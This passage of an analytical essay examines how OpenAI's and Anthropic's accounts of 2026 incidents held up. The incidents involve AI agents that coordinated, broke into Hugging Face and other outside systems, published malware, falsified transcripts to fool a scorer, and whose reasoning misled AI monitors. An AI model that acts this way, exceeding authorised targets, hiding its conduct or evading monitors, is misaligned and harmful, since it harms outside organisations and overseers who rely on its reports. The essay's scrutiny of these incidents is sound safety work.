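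The choice of transcripts mattered more than the redactions. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see what might be missing, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to identify the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

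For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for any agent that had accessed the board. The investigators sampled another 100 messages. This time they traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

This was a strong test because it compared the evidence OpenAI had selected with a record unaffected by that selection. It also changed the findings, since the investigators learned that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their transcripts only after receiving the fuller set. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, their independent report would have omitted this.

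### How the July explanations held up

| Question | Accounts in July | Findings in August | Main evidence for the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents? | OpenAI named one model, mentioned another, and gave no number of agents | About 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Transcripts matched to messages |
| Did they coordinate? | OpenAI did not mention it | They shared tools, credentials and assignments | The messages themselves |
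| Did they know it was out of bounds? | Fortune suggested they might not have considered it cheating | They often wrote that it was | Chains of thought from a sample of transcripts |
| What did they want? | Solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | An AI model's reading of their reasoning, and their earlier work |

The number of agents is the best supported of these findings. Tens of thousands took the test, and a plain text search could pick out those that had used the board. The figure of 700 depends more on a judgment about what counts as joining the attack, and some agents may have taken part only briefly.

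The agents' messages also leave little doubt that they coordinated. An agent that Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, perhaps a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Agents also agreed on ways to ask others to wait or to veto a plan, though they did not always use them well. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. The investigators warn that the AI models they used for analysis may have exaggerated how impressive the cooperation was.

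The August evidence contradicts Fortune's suggestion about the agents' awareness. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few agents refused to join, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But such misgivings rarely changed what agents did. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

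### Answers, or information about the scorer?

The dispute over motive is harder to settle. The investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, and label one or more reasons for each. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, the program that would mark their work, and 89 wanted a solution or transcripts of earlier attempts. Asked for each agent's primary reason, the model chose the scorer for around 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30 per cent.

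So almost every agent had both kinds of reason, and understanding the scorer leads only when each agent is assigned a primary one. Wijk and colleagues say they did not have time to inspect these labels carefully. They also found the two motives hard to separate, because an agent might want an earlier transcript for the solution in it or for clues about how the scorer had treated it. The labels do not support a much stronger claim than the one in their summary, that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer.

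The agents' ability to produce flags before the attack is better evidence of their motive. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. If they had wanted only the flag, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face more than two days later. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. From 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the board focused on making a cheat look legitimate. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer.

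The agents had accepted a plausible explanation of how the test worked, which was true of the published version but not of the one they were taking. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the one they had.

OpenAI's August summary gives both explanations. It calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but it also says that most agents already had the flag and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because of a check they imagined the scorer would make. Both can be true if the agents wanted worked solutions that would satisfy that check. OpenAI's July account made the matter sound simpler.

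The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. If agents are looking for answers, hiding the answers helps. If they are trying to pass a check that doesn't exist, telling them how the scorer works and rewarding them for reporting that a task is impossible would help more. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely on such tasks.

Telling new agents, truthfully, that the flag alone is enough would distinguish between the two motives. Agents worried about the scorer should submit the flag and stop, while those determined to find a proper solution should carry on. Because the internal model was unavailable, the investigators could have run this test only on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

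OpenAI ran a related experiment after the incident and found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT. This is good evidence that the stripped-down setup contributed to the break-in, but it doesn't distinguish between the two motives.

### Transcripts that agents had falsified

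The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried to alter them. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, that an agent had made the transcript misrepresent what had happened. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials. In one, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another.

As far as the investigators could tell, agents did this to fool an automated scorer, not to mislead people. That is somewhat reassuring about their intentions, but a falsified record still misleads its readers.

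The investigators searched all the transcripts for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. They argue that a forgery good enough to leave no trace would be far more sophisticated than the crude trials they saw, so they would expect to see some attempts in between. The argument is reasonable, but their search missed some of the crude cases, including one by the agent that founded the board.

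Tracing the messages gives some further protection. Artifactory stored the board separately from the transcripts, and the two agreed in nearly every sampled case. If agents had widely disguised their use of the board, many messages should have had no matching action. This comparison cannot check commands that never involved the board. Hugging Face's records are more useful for those. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a technical timeline that covers about 17,600 recovered actions. Hugging Face matched actions from the agents' own logs with logs from its platform, which it controlled.

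The investigators could not rule out that agents had tampered with the records. Many agents also wanted to remove earlier entries from their transcripts. None appeared to have succeeded by 13 July, but agents broke further into OpenAI's systems over the next six days, outside the period under review, and might have succeeded then. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, they had administrator access to the computers running Artifactory. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board before it was copied, since they had little reason to.

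### An AI analyst that believed the agents

Three people could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and then checked what they could by hand. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that took a while to catch. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

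More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked by the investigators to review the episode, suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change and, for all the agent knew, the code's owner might have too.

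A reviewer makes this mistake by accepting an operator's account because it seems plausible. The analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also the same model as some of the agents that took part in the attack. The investigators say they could not rule out that it had lied to them in its analysis, though they noticed no instance of this. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, because commercial models refused to process the attack data. Its analyst therefore had no connection with the attackers, although a model can also accept an unrelated model's account too readily.

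The bias weakens some findings more than others. An overly charitable analyst will tend to overlook deception, so the finding that agents falsified transcripts is still credible. The finding that agents rarely tried to avoid detection by humans is much less secure, because a charitable analyst would have reported the same thing even if the agents had tried fairly often. The investigators say that their searches could have missed stronger examples. OpenAI's researchers told them that the company's own monitoring had found nothing notable on this point so far, but that work was unfinished, and it too came from the company being examined.

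The investigators think a capable human with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. They also think they could not have done the inquiry in the time they had without AI help. Both claims seem right. A small random sample, read closely by people who had not seen the AI summaries, would have given some idea of how far to trust the rest.

### Seven questions about agents, none about managers

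None of the seven questions covered why staff let the test continue on 27 June, who approved the restart on 7 July, or why the monitoring was off. The terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. They also omitted three topics that were in a general proposal METR had published earlier, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it had arisen in training.

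Isaacman complained that the Starliner investigations had stopped too early in the chain of causes. The outside inquiry at OpenAI could not trace the causes past the agents' behaviour, however good its access to the transcripts. OpenAI's own report goes further but also leaves gaps. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, says the report exposes significant weaknesses in monitoring and governance but leaves broader questions about controls and standards unanswered.

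To explain the dates, OpenAI says it started from the first time a model gained administrator access to Artifactory and stopped at the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. It has also conceded that early signals should have triggered a faster response, and says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied on 27 June and someone had classed the alert as that severe, the staff on call would have needed a reason to let the test run.

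The investigators defend the arrangement as an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, invited them back twice and gave them far more data than it had first offered. But they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and they say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Second Sight depended similarly on the Post Office, which ended its contract. OpenAI was much more forthcoming than the Post Office, but it still decided how much to share.

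The two reports of 26 August are also less independent of each other than they look. OpenAI drew on the outside investigation when writing its own report, and both reports relied on OpenAI's records. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

### The incident kept getting larger

On 21 July, OpenAI described one break-in during one test. A week later it added that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services as part of the same incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It had found nothing else on the scale of the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, it disclosed the message board. It also said that agents had been using such boards since May and had continued to attack OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

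The technical report added that in May, agents in unrelated training work had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials, once to create a repository there. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July attack. The report also says that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and code that the agents behind the break-in had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Locking away the model behind the break-in would not have prevented this.

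Every addition to OpenAI's July explanation showed that the problem was older or more widespread than the explanation had implied. Anyone who had accepted that explanation would have thought that a few models went too far on one unusual test. Early accounts of complicated events usually need additions, and OpenAI had said that this one was preliminary. It also published most of the additions itself, including some that were embarrassing.

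OpenAI traces the deeper cause to training. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. It says training reinforced the cheating, and it believes agents learned to seek each other out because it had trained them to work in teams on other tasks. This explanation is plausible, and the rising rates support it. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without the team tasks and see whether it still built message boards.

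Some of the technical claims have outside support. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, although OpenAI had retained it to assist its lawyers. Reproducing the flaws confirms how agents could get out of the sandbox but does not explain why they tried. The METR and Redwood investigators did not examine the May training runs, so the explanation of the behaviour's origin still rests mainly on OpenAI's analysis of its own models.

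## Anthropic, Meta and Google: misconfiguration as an explanation, 2026

OpenAI's 21 July 2026 announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to look for similar break-ins in its own cybersecurity tests. It found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Meta and Google also said their models had entered outside systems during tests. At all three companies, the tests involved a firm called Irregular and were wrongly connected to the internet.

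A misconfigured connection explains how a model could reach a real company's server, but not why the model attacked the server or carried on despite signs that it was real.

Irregular's involvement makes it more likely that similar mistakes opened the connections at all three companies. The models may have had different reasons for what they did once online, so findings about Claude don't settle the Meta and Google cases. But Anthropic has published enough about Claude to compare the misconfiguration explanation with the alternatives.

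### Anthropic's first account

In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection open, and neither company had noticed.

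Anthropic began its search on 23 July, found three incidents the next day, and published its account on 30 July. It had reviewed 141,006 runs, six of which made up the three incidents. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not detected the break-ins. The table includes details from Anthropic's much longer September assessment.

| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it did | How its reasoning described the targets |
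|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It failed to find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in at least one run, deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document named a software package that nobody had registered on PyPI, the public store for Python software | Published malware under that name, which 15 real systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
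| An internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Attacked neighbouring machines and got into one company's system, then stopped | Simulated, until near the end |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). It argued that Claude had been told it had no internet access and so had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for simulated ones. This explanation never fitted Opus 4.7, which had the most serious impact of the three. Anthropic wrote in its own post that Opus 4.7 had recognised the company as real in all four runs and kept going.

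For the other two models, the evidence came mainly from their chains of thought. On 10 August, in a letter published by Greg Casar's office (2026), 22 members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it had stronger evidence. They cited the company's own finding that models' written reasoning often omits what drives their behaviour, and asked whether it had rerun the models under changed conditions, or examined their internal activity, to test whether "the stated belief was the real one".

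### Did Mythos 5 think it was in a simulation?

Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When PyPI's registration page tried to block bots, the model wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet" and that uploading malware to the real PyPI would not be okay. In its next piece of reasoning, it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. We cannot tell from the transcript whether this was an honest mistake or an excuse written by a model that was going to finish the task whatever the risk.

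Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real. It showed separate copies of the model the result of each command on its own, and they judged 79 per cent of the results to have come from real systems. During the incident, the original model's reasoning included a clear statement of this for about 1 per cent of its actions. The gap is very large, but it somewhat exaggerates the bias because the copies were asked directly whether the evidence looked real and had not seen the prompt, which gave the original model a reason to expect a simulation.

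The reruns are better evidence. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to uploading the package and added signs that the network was real. An investigator could do much the same with the PocketOS deletion. If Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought PyPI was simulated, it should have gone ahead less often when it had more doubt that this was so. With the added signs, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it took actions outside the sandbox about 45 per cent of the time with or without them.

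Mythos 5 changed its behaviour only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line added, it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. This is evidence against the idea that it would have attacked anything in its way. Together, the two results suggest that the model would hold back if it was certain a system was real, but would go ahead if it had fairly slight grounds for doubt.

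The blunt line may also have worked as a warning rather than as evidence, since a reminder to stay within the scope of the task had a similar effect. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when that reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Its own recent actions seem to have influenced it to continue.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after the model decided to upload the package, it acknowledged this possibility in as many as 88 per cent of answers. The figure was close to zero by the time it published the package, though it had kept receiving evidence that the internet was real. The model admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that operators would not read, and 13 per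 cent of the time otherwise. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, the model withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7 per cent.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and biased in its reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that allowed it to continue. Anthropic did not find evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools that translate the model's internal activity into words gave some hints of unstated doubt, but these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive.

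The model's reasoning also misled a second AI system. When Anthropic gave the transcript to one of its monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because it accepted the reasoning's claim that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about half. GPT-5.6 Sol had been similarly credulous when it analysed the Hugging Face transcripts. Investigators would do well to examine an agent's actions before reading its explanation of them.

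### Opus 4.7 and the research model

Opus 4.7 gave a different excuse when Anthropic questioned it during the attack. Its answers described the company as real 89 per cent of the time and claimed authorisation to enter the system 75 per cent of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given that authorisation, every answer conceded that the model had none.

Reruns fit this account fairly well. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years made almost no difference, and Opus 4.7 still engaged with the real site about two-thirds of the time. A notice on the site saying access was not permitted cut this to about 23 per cent, and almost all of that was reading rather than attacking. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's conduct did depend on whether it took itself to be authorised. Its fault was that its reasoning questioned ownership or permission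 in only 1.5 per cent of reruns.

The research model looked better at first because it stopped by itself when it recognised a real company's name. Before that, it had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and had wrongly decided that it was inside a replica. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging and suggested, with caveats, that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. But when Anthropic reran the model from the moment of recognition, it backed away within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped by luck the first time.

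Anthropic also tested other models on the same decisions. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its upload, Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of reruns, while the newer Claude Opus 5 held back every time. Both had the same opportunity, so the difference must have come from the models. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours, so a good result in one incident does not reliably predict a good result in another.

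### The incident that the first search missed

In July, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and the set contained a fourth incident.

The incident dated from January 2026, three months before the earliest one Anthropic had reported. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it another machine's network address. The model tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it from stopping. It then broke into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information. In its reasoning, the model mostly treated the machine as part of the exercise but never described it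 as simulated.

METR did not find this incident and did not need to. In July, Anthropic's staff were looking for break-ins as fast as they could. Preparing records for an outsider is different, because someone has to decide which records the outsider should have, and a gap that no one would notice internally could be embarrassing later. OpenAI's outside investigators had to discover for themselves that their first set of transcripts was incomplete. The prospect of disclosure helped dissuade Rod Ismay from an independent review of Horizon, but it can also make an organisation check its own work.

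This is one case, and Anthropic might have found the missing runs anyway. Congress was also pressing the company. The August letter had asked how Anthropic could be sure that no comparable incident remained undiscovered, and on 2 September Casar (2026) asked again whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed the fourth about a week later.

Between finding the fourth incident and disclosing it, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but finding four incidents Anthropic already knew about is a fairly easy test. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and reasoning like Mythos 5's had already fooled one Claude monitor. A harder test would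 be for someone else to hide invented break-ins among the transcripts and count how many the search caught.

### What the faulty setup does explain

Anthropic's original explanation, misconfiguration, covers more than the open internet connection, because the setup also affected what the models did. They had been given false information about the internet and no list of permitted targets, and several had tasks they could no longer complete. In every rerun where Anthropic gave the research model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, the model used it within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit but couldn't. For these two models, a working way to quit might have prevented the attack even with the internet connected.

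Anthropic also points out that models in a capture-the-flag exercise are told to attack something, and that such exercises normally include realistic details. It found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide evidence, work with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. This makes the incidents less alarming than the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

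Anthropic said in July that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks. Its later tests mostly support this. The classifiers that block hacking would have stopped all three original incidents, though the prompt's description of a hacking exercise triggered them before Claude had acted. When Anthropic scored the actions alone, the classifiers still flagged more than 40 per cent of turns. A separate safeguard in its coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents, but it would have blocked only 7 per cent of the research model's actions.

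However, Mythos 5 also misbehaved without a misconfigured connection. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. According to Greg Casar's office, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project. Anthropic has yet to publish its analysis of those transcripts, and the instructions may have been unclear there too. But an accidental connection cannot explain that conduct, so it is less likely to be the full explanation for the PyPI attack.

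### Did training teach the models to do this?

Training could have caused the behaviour described above by producing a habit of assuming that everything is simulated, a habit of continuing regardless, or both. This explanation is therefore compatible with the others.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that flawed training tasks contributed. Some tasks rewarded cheating or could not be solved without it. During a freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for various faults. Its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

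To test the idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did. Like AECL's microswitch experiment, this result shows only that the suspected cause could have produced the effect.

Other evidence suggests that training did not reward biased reasoning. If it had, such reasoning should have become more common, but the share of episodes in Mythos 5's training with mild forms of it fell from 3.4 per cent early on to 2 per cent late. The model excused reckless acts on the grounds that a website was fake in only about 0.025 per cent of episodes, and those websites were fake. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

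Anthropic now says that removing some training tasks from Mythos 5 was a mistake. These were early forms of tasks that reward a model for accepting that it has failed. Anthropic trained one version with them and one without. Staff worried that the tasks made the model lazy, and found the version without them much more usable. Alignment tests showed only a small difference between the two, within the usual variation, so Anthropic released the version without the tasks.

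A later experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with a broader set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This model is closer to the real case than the deliberately corrupted one because it started from Mythos 5. But the new set of tasks was larger than the one Anthropic had removed, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference the original decision made.

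### The letter to Congress and the retreat

In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, quoted the sentence in a list of criticisms and said that Anthropic later walked the letter back. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduced the list.

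The sentence may be true if read narrowly, since Anthropic still says it found no goals beyond the assigned task. But it presents only two explanations, a misconfiguration or misaligned goals, and leaves out the possibility that a model pursued its assigned goal with too little regard for anyone it might harm. Anthropic's own post of 31 August described that behaviour as an alignment failure. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better and took responsibility for it.

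Anthropic retreated from its July account more openly. In its September assessment, the company says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which justified publishing within a week but not including a conclusion about motive. In July, it could have said it knew how Claude had got online but did not yet know why Claude had carried on.

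The September account is more credible than the July one because it rests on experiments and makes Anthropic look worse. On 2 September, Casar had complained, among other things, that the company's reply to Congress mentioned follow-up experiments but gave very little information about the results. Anthropic has since published those results, along with the transcript of the PyPI attack.

No outside investigation has yet confirmed Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR also published two separate reviews of Anthropic that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's own report as evidence, and Anthropic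 could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the other, a November report on Anthropic's research, as separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents.

METR had apparently published no findings on the incidents by then, so the reruns remain Anthropic's own work. AI models graded most of the results because there were too many for staff to check by hand. Anyone can now read the PyPI transcript and dispute Anthropic's interpretation, but repeating the reruns requires access to Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards.

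## When to check an explanation, and who should do it

Rerunning a model many times under changed conditions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, makes sense after a break-in but would be excessive for a typo. Anyone responsible for a complicated system sees far more anomalies than they can investigate, so they need a way to decide which explanations to check.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule is to check an explanation when p × d × L is greater than C, where:

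- p is the chance that the explanation is wrong and a dangerous fault remains;
- d is the chance that the check finds the fault in time;
- L is the loss if nobody finds it;
- C is the cost of checking, including any delay.

Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the organisation pays C and still suffers the loss whenever the check misses the fault, which adds p × (1 − d) × L. The check therefore reduces the expected loss by p × d × L, and it's worth making if that is more than C.

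To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose p is 0.05, d is 0.8, L is 500 and C is 1. The check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 500 = 20, against a cost of 1. It is worth its cost as long as p is above 1 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 0.25 per cent, so a manager who is 99 per cent sure that no dangerous fault remains should still order it.

The chance p can be much smaller than the chance that the explanation is wrong, because some wrong explanations do no harm. SpaceX may have misjudged why the helium bottle came loose on CRS-7, but the repairs dealt with every credible cause.

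A check that finds nothing should lower p, though perhaps by less than people expect. In the example, the check misses a fifth of dangerous faults, so a clean result leaves about a 1 per cent chance that one remains (assuming no false alarms). A second check that caught the same share of the faults the first one missed would save about 4, and would still be worth doing. After two clean results the chance is about 0.2 per cent, and a third check isn't worth it. But repeating the same test rarely counts as such a second check. If AECL's engineers had spent a week at Tyler instead of a day, still typing too slowly to trigger the fault, they would have learned hardly anything more.

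### Updating on new evidence

The chance p should also change as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of one explanation against another by how many times likelier the new observation is under the first than under the second.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the landlord with the puddle in his tenant's kitchen starts out 95 per cent sure that the dishwasher's door seal leaked, or odds of 19 to 1 over a dripping pipe in the wall. The tenant then finds damp plaster behind the machine, which a leaking seal would cause 2 per cent of the time and a dripping pipe 40 per cent of the time. This finding is 20 times as likely if the pipe is dripping, so the odds on the seal fall from 19 to 1 to 19 to 20, slightly worse than even. If a dripping pipe is the dangerous fault in the earlier example, p has risen from 5 per cent to about 51 per cent, and the check now saves about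 205 for a cost of 1.

By the same arithmetic, a second person's agreement is often weak evidence. If a neighbour would blame the seal 90 per cent of the time when it was the cause and 80 per cent of the time when it wasn't, her agreement only raises the odds that it was the cause from 19 to 1 to about 21 to 1.

Odds between two explanations also do not account for a third. It is safer to set aside some probability for a cause nobody has thought of, and to raise that probability when an observation fits neither explanation.

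### Where the rule goes wrong

The obvious weakness is that somebody has to estimate p, often somebody who shares the operator's assumptions. AECL put the chance of the Therac-25's computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, and with a p that low, almost no check would seem worth doing.

One protection is to work out the break-even figure first and then ask what would justify believing that p is lower. In the example, the figure is 0.25 per cent, or one in 400. An organisation would need about 1,200 thoroughly checked explanations, none of them hiding a dangerous fault, to show from experience with the usual 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below one in 400. Most organisations will have no such record. They could start building one by checking a random sample of the explanations they accept, including the boring ones.

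Errors in L usually matter less. In the example, L could be ten times too high and the check would still pay.

The harder problem is that C and L often fall on different parties. If the person deciding bears all the cost of the check but only a twenty-fifth of the loss, then L is 20 for him, the check saves him 0.8, and he sensibly declines to spend 1 on it. The Post Office would have paid for a review of Horizon, but subpostmasters bore the losses when there wasn't one. OpenAI ran the tests, but the break-in was at Hugging Face. An operator in this position can apply the rule perfectly and still skip a check that is well worth making. Either the operator has to be liable for the whole loss, or someone who counts everybody's losses has to make the decision.

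### Cheap checks to make first

Some checks cost so little that there is no need to do the sum.

Preserving evidence is the one step that often can't wait, so it comes first. At Yakima in 1985, someone threw away the trays before anyone thought to test them. For an AI agent, the evidence to save is the transcript, the tool logs and the exact version of the model, stored where the agent can't reach them. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of what they have done.

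Saving a model is only useful if investigators can run it. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends pausing access to the model where possible while the developer finds out whether it reliably repeats the behaviour. That seems right if only public access is paused. OpenAI blocked even its own researchers from using its research model, which contained the danger but also prevented the most useful experiment, running the model again to see whether it repeated the behaviour.

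The next step is to write down the rival explanations and what each one predicts, which may take ten minutes. If two of them predict the same thing about all the available evidence, more study of that evidence won't show which is right, and someone needs to devise a new test. It helps to ask a person from another trade to suggest an explanation, and to include at least one that would embarrass whoever is making the list.

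The list should include innocent explanations too. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model knowingly meant harm, and that researchers who looked into alarming behaviour have mostly found benign reasons for it. They didn't choose those cases at random, so their findings don't justify assuming innocence the next time, but a check can clear an operator.

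The next step is to try to reproduce the event under conditions as close as possible to the original. The operator usually knows those conditions best, as Hager found with the typist at Tyler.

### Objections to routine checking

One therapist saw about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on the Therac-25 in a day. If she had stopped to investigate each one, nobody would have been treated. Checking also takes time from the people best able to prevent the next failure, and delay can itself do harm. C should include all of this, and for most small anomalies it will outweigh the benefit of checking. An organisation can still log every anomaly, which takes little effort, and investigate a pattern such as 40 malfunctions in a day, even if no single malfunction justifies an investigation.

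A second objection is that outsiders don't know enough. They may replace a roughly correct explanation with a confident wrong one, or end up relying on the operator for their facts, as NASA may have done with the Camry's memory. This does limit what outsiders can find out unaided, but testing an explanation takes less knowledge than producing one. SpaceX blamed a loose helium bottle, and NASA's reviewers could test a rival explanation, that oxygen had leaked into the gap around a pipe, without knowing how to build a Falcon 9. They also had SpaceX's data, and an investigator can consult the operator's experts without letting them write the conclusion.

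I think the most serious objection is that people who expect interrogation may stop reporting things, which would leave nothing to check. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also worked as an airline pilot, argues in *Just Culture* that people stop giving honest accounts when organisations use those accounts to punish them. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, he starts from the principle that what people did made sense to them at the time, given what they could see and were trying to do. The investigator's job is to recover that point of view. He advises letting operators tell the whole story before showing them any recordings, then going back over the moments when they made decisions and asking what they had noticed and expected.

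Dekker's argument is mostly about operators' experience, so it isn't a case for accepting their explanations. Only the Therac-25's operator could say why pressing P seemed harmless, but Dekker's approach doesn't give her the same authority on what was wrong inside the machine. His approach does count heavily against the Post Office's method, which was to start by assuming the subpostmaster was guilty.

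Dekker is also sceptical about root causes. He thinks investigators construct a cause, rather than find one, by choosing where to look and where to stop. If he is right, independent investigators make these choices too, so they should publish enough evidence for readers to disagree with them.

Aviation has a fairly good way to protect honest reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport after the crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake and told their own airline, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting programme in response, but pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could take away their licences, so it asked NASA to run the programme, which NASA has done since 1976. NASA's analysts remove names from the reports, and the FAA doesn't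 use the reports to punish anyone, except for crimes and accidents. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually escape the penalty. NASA doesn't verify every report but treats them as leads, which is roughly how any untested explanation should be treated.

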